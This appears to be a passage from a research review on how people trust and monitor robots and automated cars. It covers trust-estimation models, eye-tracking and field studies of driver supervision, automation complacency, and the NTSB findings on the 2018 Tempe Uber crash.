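One weakness of the original model is that it counts each task only as a success or a failure and updates trust only when the task ends. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues, 2024) updates trust 20 times during each task, in which a robot arm carries a tile past an obstacle. A person first demonstrates the task by moving the arm by hand, and a neural network learns from these demonstrations to score each of the robot's movements.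 A score above a fitted threshold adds to α, and a score at or below it adds to β. The model also gradually discounts older experience.

Dagdanov and colleagues compared this refined version with the original on one participant, a 25-year-old man with experience of robots, over five test runs. The original was more accurate on the first two runs, with errors of 5.6 and 0.1 percentage points, compared with 9.3 and 0.9 for the refined version. The robot failed on the third run, and from then on the refined version was much more accurate, with errors of 8.9, 3.5 and 0.2 points, compared with 19.2, 18.6 and 18.2 for the original. After that first failure, the man reported "High Distrust", which counts as 10% trust, while the original model's estimate was still about 29%.

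The man's trust changed faster than the original model's estimates could, possibly because stabilisation slows them down. But results from one participant can't show which version is better for people in general. He rated his trust only at the end of each run, so the test doesn't show whether the 20 estimates within a run were right.

Other refinements use evidence beyond the person's own experience with one task. *TIP* (2023), a model for teams of several people and several robots, is inspired by online marketplaces, where a buyer can look up the reputation of a seller she has never dealt with. Similarly, a nurse can form an opinion of the delivery robot from what a colleague tells her. Soh and colleagues, whose work *TIP* also describes, predict how trust carries over from one task to another. Their approach is closer to what a supervisor needs if her robot works well in corridors but poorly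 in lifts.

### Which model predicts best

Researchers can compare these models by running several on the same ratings, as two of the studies did. Rezaei Khavas and colleagues were therefore a little too pessimistic when they wrote in 2020 that the models could not be compared. Their reasons were that each model belongs to its own domain and that they knew of no scale for judging accuracy.

| Data | Model | Error |
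|---|---|---|
| Xu, 21 people | OPTIMo, one update per session | 0.12 |
| Xu, 21 people | Time-series equation, same coefficients for everyone | 0.14 |
| Xu, 21 people | OPTIMo, updates every three seconds | 0.16 |
| Xu, 21 people | Time-series equation, separate coefficients for each person | 0.32 |
| Guo and Yang, 39 people | Beta model | 0.072 |
| Guo and Yang, 39 people | Time-series equation | 0.101 |
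| Guo and Yang, 39 people | OPTIMo, robot's performance only | 0.139 |

The models' errors on Xu's data are not comparable with those on Guo and Yang's, because the tasks and the number of ratings differed. Within each study, the researchers' own model had the lowest error. OPTIMo had a slightly lower error than the time-series equation in Xu's test, but a higher one in Guo and Yang's.

The changes Guo and Yang made to OPTIMo probably explain much of this. They wanted all three models to use the same information, so they removed the supervisor's interventions and left only the robot's record of success and failure. The comparison fairly tests which update rule best predicts trust from that record, but it is a poor test of OPTIMo as Xu and Dudek designed it, because interventions were the evidence most closely related to trust in Xu's study.

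The time-series equation was also at a disadvantage in one of Xu's tests, because separate coefficients for each person had to be fitted from only five ratings. So little data may explain the error of 0.32. The version with coefficients shared across people did much better, but it also used a measure of how often the drone had lost sight of its target, which OPTIMo did not have.

Neither study included the simplest rule, which is to repeat the person's last known rating. In Guo and Yang's data, most people's trust settled after the early trials, so this rule might predict trust quite well. Without this comparison, one can't tell how much of the Beta model's accuracy comes from its account of successes and failures and how much from receiving a new rating every ten trials.

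An error of 0.072, or about 7 points out of 100, is also larger than the effect of a typical task in the memory experiment, where even bad advice moved trust by only 4 or 5 points. If trust changed by similar amounts in the drone experiment, the Beta model can roughly estimate how much a person trusts the drones, but it can't reliably estimate how much a single failure changed that trust.

In their 2025 study of search-and-rescue robots, Williams and colleagues examined whether a model should be fitted to one person, to a group of similar people or to everyone. They used a linear equation like Lee and Moray's, but with separate coefficients for when the robots did better and worse than expected. They fitted it to each supervisor's first full session and tested it on the second. Including two earlier levels of trust in the equation instead of one made little difference for any supervisor,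 which supports the assumption that current trust depends mainly on trust a moment earlier.

The version fitted to everyone had the largest worst-case error. More surprisingly, the versions for the "pessimistic" and "optimistic" groups had smaller worst-case errors than the individual versions. Williams and colleagues suggest that people reacted differently in the two sessions, so a model fitted closely to one person's first session captured quirks that did not last. This is plausible, but they compared the models by the largest error for any person. If each group's figure covers only its own members, the optimistic group had an advantage, because a group of about four is less likely than a group of 51 to include someone very hard to predict.

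A hospital predicting a new supervisor's trust would probably do best to start with a model fitted to many people and adjust it as she gives ratings, as Guo and Yang do. Assigning her to a group may also help, but researchers first need to show that a few early ratings are enough to pick the right one.

### A supervisor who has stopped looking

In these tests, people could generally see how the machine was doing, which makes the results hard to apply to routine supervision. Guo and Yang list this among their limitations, since their model assumes that the robot either succeeds or fails and that the person learns which straight away.

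Their own example shows how easily the assumption can fail. A home robot reminds an elderly woman of a medical appointment, but the doctor has moved it and the robot has not updated the calendar. She doesn't check, and finds out only when she arrives. Until then, she has no reason to trust the robot less, although it has already failed.

The supervisor in the earlier example checks 20 of 200 deliveries, sees no errors and doesn't hear about the four trays that the robot misplaced. With the same starting point and weights as before, the Beta model gives three different predictions, depending on what counts as her experience.

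- If the researcher enters the robot's full record, expected trust is 0.94.
- If only the 20 runs she checked count, it is 0.83.
- If she assumes that every run she didn't check went well, it is 0.98.

The full record is the easiest input to get because the robot keeps a log, but it includes four failures she doesn't know about. Choosing between the other two predictions requires knowing how she thinks about runs she did not see. The existing data can't settle this, because both rules predict the same ratings when a person sees every result.

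How the supervisor treats unchecked runs also affects her trust in the long run. If she checks a random tenth of the runs, the robot keeps succeeding 98% of the time, and she ignores the unchecked runs, her trust settles at 0.96. That is the same level as if she watched every run, but it takes ten times as many runs to reach. If she instead counts the unchecked runs as successes, her trust settles above 0.99, higher only because she checked less.

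OPTIMo has a related problem. It treats a takeover as a sign of low trust, so a long period without takeovers raises its estimate of trust. This is reasonable if the supervisor is watching the drone, but a supervisor who is answering the phone doesn't take over either, whatever she thinks of the drone. The model has no input for where she is looking, so it would tend to count distraction as trust. This error matters more if a robot takes the estimate into account when it decides what to do, as in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) and *Trust-Aware Planning* (2021).

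Xu's experiment largely avoided the problem by encouraging people to pay attention. Participants earned points for following the route, but at a tenth of the normal rate while they were steering, and they lost points if they let the drone drift too far away. The gamepad also vibrated to prompt them to report their trust. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the simulation paused if someone went 45 seconds without reporting their trust. Frequent questions are a sensible way to collect data, but they may also remind people to look at the robot, and a hospital supervisor gets no such reminders.

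The sessions were also short. Guo and Yang's participants completed all 100 trials in about an hour, and the alerts stayed equally reliable throughout. Under those conditions, people have little reason to stop monitoring the machine and cannot be surprised by a drop in its reliability.

### From predicted trust to a predicted check

To predict how likely the supervisor is to check the robot's work, a model needs a second equation that combines her trust with the effort of monitoring, her workload and the harm an error would do. Even a perfect prediction of trust would not be enough, because she may trust the robot equally on every delivery and still check the insulin but not the linen.

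Some existing models predict behaviour. John Lee's equation predicts when operators use automatic control, and OPTIMo predicts when a supervisor takes over. For the participant whose weights Xu reports, OPTIMo correctly predicted whether they would take over in 72% of the three-second windows. But we can't tell from either prediction how often a supervisor checks the robot and finds nothing wrong, which is how nearly all checks of a reliable robot end.

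In a separate experiment on monitoring, Lee found that operators looked more often at automation they didn't trust. This supports using trust as one input to a model of monitoring, but the experiment doesn't give an equation for how much less often someone looks when their trust rises by a given amount.

Guo and Yang describe work in the opposite direction by Lu and Sarter, who used eye-tracking to infer trust from how long people looked at things and how their gaze moved. This method could help a robot detect that its supervisor has become wary. It can't show on its own that trust determines monitoring, because the estimate of trust already comes from where the person looks.

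A better test would record each check as well as each trust rating, and hide the results of tasks that the person chose not to check. Researchers could then fit one equation for how results change trust and another for how trust and circumstances change checking, and see whether the two together predict a new person's checks. The experiment behind Guo and Yang's data came close to this. Participants could see only the steering display or the drones' pictures at any one time, so they had to keep deciding when to switch. The Beta model uses their ratings and the record of correct and incorrect alerts, but not the switches.

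## Whether people watch a robot less when they trust it

Counting how often a supervisor checks a robot is hard in a hospital but fairly easy in a driving simulator, where a check is often a look at the road. An eye tracker records where the driver is looking many times a second. Researchers divide the scene into areas such as the road, the mirrors and a tablet, then measure how often and for how long the driver looks at each. Like the supervisor of a delivery robot, the driver of an automated car has to decide how much attention to give a machine that usually works.

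### Eye tracking in simulated cars

In *Keep your scanners peeled*, Hergeth, Lorenz and colleagues (2016) studied 35 people who did a visually demanding task while a simulated car drove itself. People who reported more trust tended to monitor the automation less often. Monitoring also fell as trust rose over the session. This change over time is more relevant to repeated use than the comparison between people, who may differ in both trust and looking habits for other reasons. But both the rise in trust and the fall in monitoring could also come from getting used to the simulator.

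The relation between trust and monitoring was modest. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports correlations in this experiment of −0.25 for people's general tendency to trust automation and −0.27 for their trust in the situation at hand. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation, and −1 would mean a perfect one, with monitoring falling as trust rose. At −0.27, the more trusting of two randomly chosen drivers would look less often about 59 times in 100, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. With only 35 drivers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.55 to slightly above zero.

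In *How the initial level of trust in automated driving impacts drivers' behaviour*, Manchon, Bueno and Navarro (2022) sent a questionnaire to 90 people and invited the 20 most trusting and the 20 least trusting to spend 30 minutes in a simulated car on a motorway. The car drove itself, and the participants could read, text or play games on a tablet. The distrustful drivers watched the road 43.4% of the time, compared with 28.3% for the trustful ones. The number of glances did not differ reliably between the groups, so the distrustful drivers probably looked for longer each time.

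Both groups also looked less at the road, mirrors and dashboard as the drive went on. These glances fell by 28%, mostly between the first ten minutes and the next ten, while self-reported trust rose. When two staged hazards, a roadworks area and a slow lorry, made the car brake hard, people looked at the road more for a while.

The gap between 43.4% and 28.3% probably overstates how much trust affects where ordinary drivers look, because the experiment left out people with moderate trust. The distrustful group also had 14 women and 6 men, while the trustful group had 6 women and 14 men. Gender was related to where people looked in one of the analyses, so trust may not explain the whole difference.

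How closely people watch a machine may also depend on what they trust about it. In *A Meta-Analytic Approach to Investigating the Relationship Between Human-Automation Trust and Attention*, Sato, Inman and colleagues (2023) combined three experiments in which people worked alongside an automated monitoring system. People who trusted the system's performance more looked at it less, but trust in how it worked or in what its designers intended it for showed no such relation. Similarly, a hospital supervisor might think highly of a robot's manufacturer and still check every run because she has seen the robot take the wrong lift.

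### How strong the relation is across studies

Patton averaged the published correlations between trust and monitoring and got −0.14. Without one study, by Pak and colleagues, the average was −0.31. At that value, trust would account for about a tenth of the variation in monitoring between people.

In the study by Pak and colleagues, participants could ask for extra information before they accepted or rejected an automated suggestion. Those who trusted the automation more asked for information more often, with a correlation of 0.35. Patton separates this study from the others because opening and working through new information takes more effort than a glance. The distinction makes sense, but a hospital supervisor who reads a robot's log or calls a ward also makes that effort. The omitted study may therefore be the closest to her situation.

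The figure of −0.31 also rests on very little data. It is the average of three correlations. Two come from the same 35 drivers in Hergeth and colleagues' experiment, and the third, −0.41, comes from the six students in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant. If we count each group once and weight it by its size, the average is about −0.28. Adding the 45 people in Pak and colleagues' study raises it to about 0.05. People who trust a machine probably glance at it less, but there is hardly any evidence that they do fewer of the checks that take effort.

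### Failures that people miss

These correlations concern where people looked, but a supervisor also has to notice when something is wrong. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), with 40 people using a desktop flight simulation. The participants did a tracking task and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They were also supposed to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

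Each person completed four 30-minute sessions. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some people, either low or high, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine caught substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. When people only had to monitor, they detected failures very well, and the routine's reliability made no difference.

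The failures were therefore easy enough to see, but people missed them when they had other work to do. The small number of failures may not fully explain this, since some of the people with a constant routine had an unreliable one. They may have watched it less because it no longer surprised them. But the experiment measured how many failures people caught, so it can't show directly whether they trusted the routine more or looked at it less.

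### Why a reliable robot is hard to supervise

The delivery robot makes one error in 50 runs, or about one every two and a half days. Suppose an update reduces this to one in 500. A supervisor who checks every run will then see an error about once every 25 days, and nearly every check will seem like wasted time. She will also get less practice at recognising errors.

People miss a larger share of the things they are looking for when those things are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. They also gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

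A more reliable machine can still let fewer errors through, even when the person checking it misses a larger share of them. In a thousand pictures, missing 7% of 500 tools leaves 35 unfound, while missing 30% of 10 tools leaves only 3. If the same rates applied to the delivery robot, making it ten times as reliable would still reduce the number of bad trays that reach patients. But the hospital would be wrong to assume that the supervisor will catch the same share of errors as before. It may count on her to catch 93% of them when she catches only 70%.

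The rates for a real supervisor could be quite different. A person searching a picture has to look at it and give an answer, but the supervisor may not look at all. She also has to keep watching for hours, and people tend to get worse at detecting rare events the longer a session lasts.

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which people directed 75.4% of their gaze at the road when they drove and 41.2% when the car drove itself. The people in that study also had other tasks. Cai and colleagues gave their own 34 drivers no other task and required them to be ready to take control. These drivers spent similar shares of their time looking through the windscreen in both modes. The two studies differ in other ways, but this contrast fits what Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found when monitoring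 was people's only job.

A heavy workload can also reduce monitoring without increasing trust. Patton describes an experiment by Zhang and Yang in which people looked at the automated task less when they were busier, although their trust and reliance didn't change. In another experiment, by Karpinsky and colleagues, people looked at the automated task less even though they also trusted the automation less.

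### When a missed failure counts as complacency

Moray and Inagaki (2000) argue in *Attention and Complacency* that a person is complacent only if she looks less often than an optimal observer would in her place. They object to calling her complacent just because she missed a failure, since even a sensible checking policy misses some.

Suppose a warning light stays on for 10 seconds, and an operator has enough other work that her best policy is to check it every 30 seconds. She will catch about a third of the warnings. A colleague with the same work who checks once a minute will catch about a sixth. Both miss most of the warnings, but only the colleague is complacent. To tell this, we need to know how often each of them checked and how often they should have, as well as how many warnings they caught.

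The objection applies to the experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh. An operator has good reason to watch an automated routine whose reliability keeps changing. If the routine has behaved the same way for 20 minutes, she can reasonably give more attention to the fuel task. An optimal observer might also have caught fewer failures when reliability was constant. The experiment shows that people can be a weak safeguard when they have other work, but it doesn't show that they watched the routine less than they should have.

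In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) accept that complacency means monitoring below some standard, and add that it should visibly affect performance. They argue that later experiments have supplied such a standard. In one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, participants ran a simulated life-support system with an automatic aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew which readings participants had to open to verify each diagnosis, so they could compare those with the readings participants did open. Participants often opened too few.

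This is a good reply because it measures checking directly rather than inferring it from missed failures. Of the experiments discussed here, the one by Bahner and colleagues comes closest to meeting Moray and Inagaki's standard. It still falls a little short, because the readings needed to verify a diagnosis are not necessarily worth opening every time. Someone who fully verifies every diagnosis gets little benefit from an aid that is usually right.

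The driving studies don't meet the standard. Hergeth and colleagues showed how monitoring varied with trust, but not how much monitoring the drive required. In Manchon and colleagues' simulator, participants could not take control, so nothing they saw on the road could have helped them avoid a crash. An optimal observer would have had little practical reason to look, so by that measure even the trustful drivers watched the road too much.

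### Trust and reliance

Trust also only weakly predicts whether a supervisor relies on the robot. Patton collected studies that measured trust by questionnaire and recorded whether people used the automation or followed its advice. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for only about 2% of the variation in reliance between people. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest is very uncertain because it came from Muir and Moray's study of six students.

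Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found a low average correlation between trust and reliance across people. They separately reviewed experiments in which researchers changed the automation's reliability and found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised reliance.

These results are compatible. Suppose each of ten supervisors trusts a robot more and sends it more often after an update. The supervisor who trusts it most may still send it less often than some others do, because she works next to the ward or likes to carry the trays herself. Trust and reliance would then rise together in every supervisor, while the correlation between the two across supervisors stayed close to zero. A low correlation across people is therefore weak evidence that trust has no effect on what they do.

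Self-confidence probably explains part of the gap between trust and use. In Patton's experiment with a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high and their confidence in themselves was low. This agrees with John Lee's earlier results from the pasteurisation plant. A questionnaire that covers only the robot can't show how people's trust in it compares with their confidence in themselves.

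### Hands on the steering wheel

In *Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation*, Petkac, Sato and colleagues (2025) compared trust ratings with where drivers held their hands. They used video of 25 drivers during eight near-collisions in a simulated automated car, and scored hand positions from 1 (both hands resting off the wheel) to 5 (at least one hand at the top). Earlier research had treated higher hand positions as a sign of lower trust.

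The car behaved the same way for everyone, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel, hold a foot over the brake and watch the road. They told the other group only to be ready to take over if the car asked. The average hand score was 3.60 in the group with the stricter instructions and 2.45 in the other. Self-reported trust did not differ reliably between the groups on either of two questionnaires.

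Petkac and colleagues conclude that behaviour may capture aspects of trust that questionnaires overlook. A simpler explanation is that people put their hands on the wheel because the researchers had told them to. The researchers acknowledge that instructions may have influenced the results, but they discuss this only for the group that had to wait for a request from the car.

The hand scores were also a doubtful measure of trust within each group. Their only significant correlation with the questionnaires was −0.65, between hand position and distrust, among the dozen or so drivers who only had to be ready to take over. Drivers with higher hands reported less distrust, although higher hands were supposed to indicate less trust. This result may well be due to chance, given how few drivers there were and how many correlations the researchers tested.

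The experiment shows more convincingly that an instruction can change what people do while their reported trust stays much the same. A hospital rule could similarly change how often supervisors check a robot without much changing how far they say they trust it.

### Using trust ratings in place of monitoring data

Suppose a hospital wants to identify supervisors who rarely check their robots, using only their trust ratings. Even if the correlation between trust and monitoring is −0.31, using the ratings to guess how much each supervisor checks would reduce the typical error by only about 5%, compared with assuming that everyone checks the average amount. To halve the error, the correlation would have to be about −0.87.

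Ratings are more useful for tracking changes in the same people. In the experiments that Patton reviewed, trust and reliance consistently rose together when the automation became more reliable. So if supervisors' average trust rises after an update to the robot, they will probably rely on it more too, although the ratings may exaggerate the increase. There is less evidence that monitoring falls at the same time, and it comes mainly from Hergeth and colleagues' single-session simulator study. A rise in trust is a good reason to look at how often people check the robot, but it can't show how much their checking has fallen.

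Patton suggests that researchers could also use monitoring to measure trust, as Lu and Sarter did with eye tracking. But a supervisor may look less just because she is busy, as in the experiments by Zhang and Yang and by Karpinsky and colleagues. To infer her trust from her gaze, researchers would at least need to know what else she had to do at the time.

Even a complete record of where she looked would not show what she noticed. She might see the robot on camera moving down a corridor and not realise it is the wrong one. To find out whether her monitoring works, the hospital needs to compare the errors she catches with the errors the robot makes, recorded independently of her checks.

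## How supervision changes over weeks and months of use

Most of the laboratory experiments lasted an hour or two, but a hospital supervisor may work with the same robot for years. In Manchon and colleagues' simulator study, monitoring fell mostly early in the half-hour drive. Researchers have to follow the same people for longer to learn whether the decline resumes over later days or months.

### Why cars supply most of the data

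Much of this research uses partly automated cars, because people already drive them every day and researchers can fit them with cameras. These cars have what engineers call Level 2 automation, which means they steer within a lane and keep their distance from the vehicle ahead. The driver still has to supervise the system and intervene when safety requires it (Stapel, Happee and colleagues, 2022, *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*). Her position is much like the hospital supervisor's.

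The comparison is weak in other respects. A driver who looks away for five seconds may miss her only chance to brake, while the hospital supervisor can still check a delivery by ringing the ward an hour later. Looking at the road takes almost no effort, but ringing the ward takes a few minutes. The driver also sits inside the machine she supervises, so its errors can kill her. If drivers watch less and less despite that danger, people who supervise delivery robots probably will too. If drivers keep watching, it is riskier to infer that robot supervisors will, because the drivers may be watching only out of concern for their own safety or because the car prompts them when they seem inattentive.

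### Two field studies with different results

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) followed ten volunteers who drove a Volvo S90. The car had adaptive cruise control, which controls speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, which also keeps the car centred in its lane. Instruments recorded every trip. The researchers counted drivers as disengaged if they took both hands off the wheel or used electronics such as a phone.

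The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone, compared with when they drove manually. With adaptive cruise control alone, the same people in the same car were disengaged about as often as in manual driving, or less. Growing familiarity with the Volvo alone would not explain this difference, because it should have raised disengagement with cruise control too. Drivers using cruise control still have to steer, which keeps their hands and eyes occupied.

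The Delft study by Stapel and colleagues lasted longer. It started with 20 drivers who had never used Level 2 automation and were given a car for daily use. They drove without automation for a month and then used it as they liked for about two months, with some data extending to 12 weeks. The researchers could recover the automation's status for only ten drivers, three in Teslas and seven in BMWs. One BMW driver supplied only a week of data with automation, so the analysis of change over time covered the other nine.

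On motorways, the Tesla drivers used the full system 63% of the time and the BMW drivers 57%. On roads with speed limits below 70 km/h, both groups used it less than 8% of the time. Use didn't change over the first six weeks. After that, manual driving rose from about 25% to 35% of motorway driving, so there was no sign that people handed more of the driving to the car over time.

These figures measure reliance. To measure monitoring, Stapel and colleagues tried to infer from video of drivers' heads whether the drivers were looking at the road, the mirrors or something else. The method was right only 69% of the time, which the researchers considered too inaccurate to use, so they measured how much drivers moved their heads instead. They found no consistent change as drivers gained experience.

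### Measures, cars or people

The two studies' findings may be compatible. A driver can take her hands off the wheel or look down at a phone while barely moving her head, so the disengagement that grew in the Volvo could also have grown in the Delft cars without showing up in the head-movement data. Head movement is also hard to interpret. Stapel and colleagues point out that a still head could mean that a driver is concentrating on the road or that her mind is wandering.

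The cars' different limits on hands-free driving could matter too. The BMW allowed 25 seconds at a time, and the Tesla allowed 15. A Tesla driver who exceeded the limit three times lost lane keeping for the rest of the drive. Such rules might have discouraged people from taking their hands off the wheel, but the Delft analysis, which covered use and head movement, did not test this.

Each of the two studies had about ten drivers, too few to represent drivers in general, and one or two unusual drivers could have a large effect on the result. The eight Delft drivers whose details are known were all men, with an average age of 49, who drove 30,000 to 40,000 km a year. People with so much practice may have settled habits that two months of automation do little to change.

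Differences in what the studies measured seem the most likely explanation for their different results. Finding no change in the head movements of nine people is weak evidence that they kept watching the road. The Volvo trial is better evidence that supervision can deteriorate, because handling a phone competes directly with watching the road. Taking both hands off the wheel is more ambiguous, since a driver can do that and still look ahead.

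The Delft study also shows that comparisons between automated and manual driving need care, because manual driving can change once drivers have automation. When the Tesla drivers drove manually on motorways, the spread of their head angles was 13.5 degrees in the first month, before they had automation, and 15.7 degrees afterwards. Stapel and colleagues suggest that drivers with automation chose to drive manually in situations that required more looking around, such as lane changes. Automation seemed to reduce head movement compared with this later manual driving, but it made no difference compared with the first month.

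The same kind of choice could have affected the Volvo trial. If its drivers gradually learned to save Pilot Assist for easy stretches of road, they might have taken their hands off the wheel more often while using it, even if they became no more careless on any given stretch.

### Longer records of where drivers look

Stapel and colleagues also describe a four-week road study by Russell and colleagues with 120 drivers, far more than in either of the other trials. People did something besides driving 60% of the time, whether or not the automation was on, and they looked away from the road equally often in both cases. They responded to requests to hold the steering wheel as quickly in the fourth week as in the first. Because those responses were prompted, they don't show that people kept monitoring the car unprompted.

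In the first week, some of Russell's drivers deliberately ignored the requests to see what the car would do, which was risky. A hospital supervisor could test the robot more safely by putting a box in an empty corridor and watching how the robot gets round it.

Morando and colleagues recorded 17 drivers over ten months. When the car was steering and controlling its speed, the drivers looked at the centre of the road slightly less than when they drove manually, although each look at the road lasted longer. The comparison is between two ways of driving, so it can't show whether attention changed over the ten months.

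Schnebelen and colleagues tested for change over seven weeks. They studied scan paths, the sequences in which a driver's eyes move between parts of the scene, while people followed another car. Some participants were experienced drivers and others had no licence. With automation, participants devoted less of their gaze to what they would need to control the car and more to the scenery and to supervising the system. The shift became noticeable once they gave up all physical control, but it did not change significantly over the seven weeks.

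This suggests that much of the change in where people look happens as soon as the machine takes over, rather than gradually over weeks. But following another car is a fairly specific task, and a driver on her hundredth commute with a phone beside her might behave differently.

### A car that sometimes asks for help

The events on each drive may matter more than the number of drives. In 2024, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested this in two simulator experiments on city driving. In the first, 22 people drove the same 25-minute commute five times, a day or two apart. The car handled everything correctly until near the end of the last drive. In the second, 23 other people drove the route in a car that reached its limits five times per drive, for example at certain left turns or in heavy rain. Each time, it gave the driver four seconds' notice to take over.

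Nineteen minutes into the fifth drive, both cars failed without warning. They did not respond to a 10 km/h speed limit sign and kept going towards a construction barrier. A driver who was paying attention had almost six seconds from the sign to prevent a collision.

| | Car that never asked for help | Car that announced its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Had not intervened by the sign | 19 | 15 |
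| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or collided | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had experienced the car's limits reacted faster, and the difference was medium-sized. They also reported less trust in the car. The differences in collisions and near-collisions could easily be due to chance.

It is less clear that the limits made people monitor more. Both groups looked away from the road about 20% of the time, with no reliable change from drive to drive. Both cars warned drivers who looked away for too long, which may have kept this figure down. People whose car announced its limits supervised the car better, in that they looked more at the instrument panel, which showed whether the automation was on. Their total time looking away was about the same, so they probably spent less of it on things like the tablet beside them.

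Practice could also explain the faster reactions. By the time the car failed, people in the second experiment had received at least 20 requests to take over, while those in the first had received none. The experiments also took place months apart with separately recruited participants, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Drivers of the faultless car seemed to look away for longer at a time over successive drives, although the researchers did not test this trend statistically. The trend partly reversed on the last drive, perhaps because people expected the experiment to end with a surprise. A hospital supervisor has no such reason to become more alert on a particular day.

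### Trust after a break

Supervisors also spend time away from a robot, such as when they go on holiday or temporarily move to another ward. In *The Interaction Gap*, Hunter, Konishi and colleagues studied how a week away affects trust, using ratings from 25 people who supervised a simulated Level 2 car in two sessions of about 45 minutes, one week apart. The car stopped smoothly at some crossings and abruptly at others, and participants could brake if they thought it was driving unreliably.

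During the first session, self-reported trust rose for 17 people and fell for 7. Over the following week, it fell for 12 of the 17 whose trust had risen and rose for 6 of the 7 whose trust had fallen. The correlation between the first-session change and the change over the following week was −0.57. Hunter and colleagues conclude that people "forget" some of the trust or distrust they have gained.

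Random error in the ratings could produce much the same pattern. Suppose nobody's trust changed and each rating was the person's usual level plus some error. Someone who by chance gave too high a rating at the end of the first session would seem to have gained trust during the session and lost it over the week. If the errors were independent and equally large each time, they alone would produce a correlation of −0.5 between the two changes. Some of the changes were probably real, since far more people gained trust than lost it, but the correlation is poor evidence of forgetting.

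The Munich experiments support a small effect of this kind. Average trust tended to dip slightly between the early drives, and the dips shrank as people gained experience. Hunter and colleagues also describe a study by Hartwich and colleagues that found no significant change in trust over eight weeks. Participants in that study had used a simulator that never made an error, and they gave their second trust rating just before riding in a real automated car.

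In another study, Beggiato and colleagues had people make ten drives with adaptive cruise control over two months. Trust rose at first and levelled off after about the fifth drive. Together, these results suggest that a supervisor who has worked with a robot for months will trust it about as much after two weeks' leave as she did before. This could be a problem if someone updated the robot's software while she was away, because her trust would be based on how the old version performed.

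### Repeated sessions with a robot

The evidence on robots other than cars is thinner. In *Modelling Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions* (Ahmad, Alzahrani and colleagues, 2023), 45 people at Swansea University played a card game four times against NAO, a small humanoid robot. An experimenter in another room secretly controlled the robot, using the same strategy for everyone.

Each player started with 15 cards and tried to be the first to get rid of them. On its turn, the robot discarded two to four cards and claimed what they were, for instance three kings. The participant could accept the claim without seeing the cards, or challenge it. If she challenged a true claim, she had to take the cards, and if the claim was false, the robot took them back.

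A player who challenges the robot is checking whether it is bluffing, and she takes an extra card if she is wrong. If that card hurts her as much as an extra card in the robot's hand helps her, she gains on average from challenging only when the robot is more likely to be bluffing than telling the truth. A driver gives up much less by glancing at the road.

Average self-reported trust rose from 0.78 after the first game to 0.83 after the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 1. How often people challenged the robot did not change significantly, and Ahmad and colleagues found no relation between trust ratings and challenges. So people can come to trust a robot more without checking it less, at least in a game where it has a reason to deceive them. But whatever a player thinks of the robot, she may also challenge a claim because of the cards she holds, for example if she has two kings and the robot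 claims to have three.

Unchecked tasks can also distort the estimate of trust in the same study's mathematical model. The model bases a player's experience on the share of her challenges in which the robot was truthful. If she never challenges the robot, and so verifies nothing, the model counts her experience as perfect and her predicted trust rises towards the maximum.

A follow-up by Alzahrani, Robinson and Ahmad, *A Three-Layered Framework for Estimating Human Trust in Robots During Repeated Interactions*, put the robot on the participant's side. It advised 45 people on whether to accept an opponent's claims, and trust rose from 0.80 to 0.85 over four games. Participants could reject the advice, but that meant deciding not to rely on the robot rather than checking it.

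More experience doesn't always bring more trust. Ahmad and colleagues describe earlier work by Desai in which trust ratings stayed much the same across sessions, and people familiar with the robot trusted it less than others did. The sample was small, but the result is plausible because someone who knows a robot well might also know more of its faults.

Very few of these studies can show how monitoring changes over weeks. In both Swansea experiments, each participant finished within a single day, with five minutes between games. Hunter and colleagues report only trust, not monitoring. Even among the driving studies, only Schnebelen's and the Munich experiments clearly tracked where people looked from one session to the next. Alzahrani and colleagues describe research on trust in long-term or repeated use of robots as limited, and research on monitoring seems to be even scarcer.

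### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

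The car had driven itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. It was travelling at 45 mph when a woman began to cross the road with a bicycle, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away. It kept tracking her but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, it could not avoid one within its braking limits. Uber had designed the system not to use emergency braking only to reduce the severity of a crash, and relied on the operator to intervene.

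The operator was looking down towards her phone, which she had placed near the bottom of the centre console at the start of the trip. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, and called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency.

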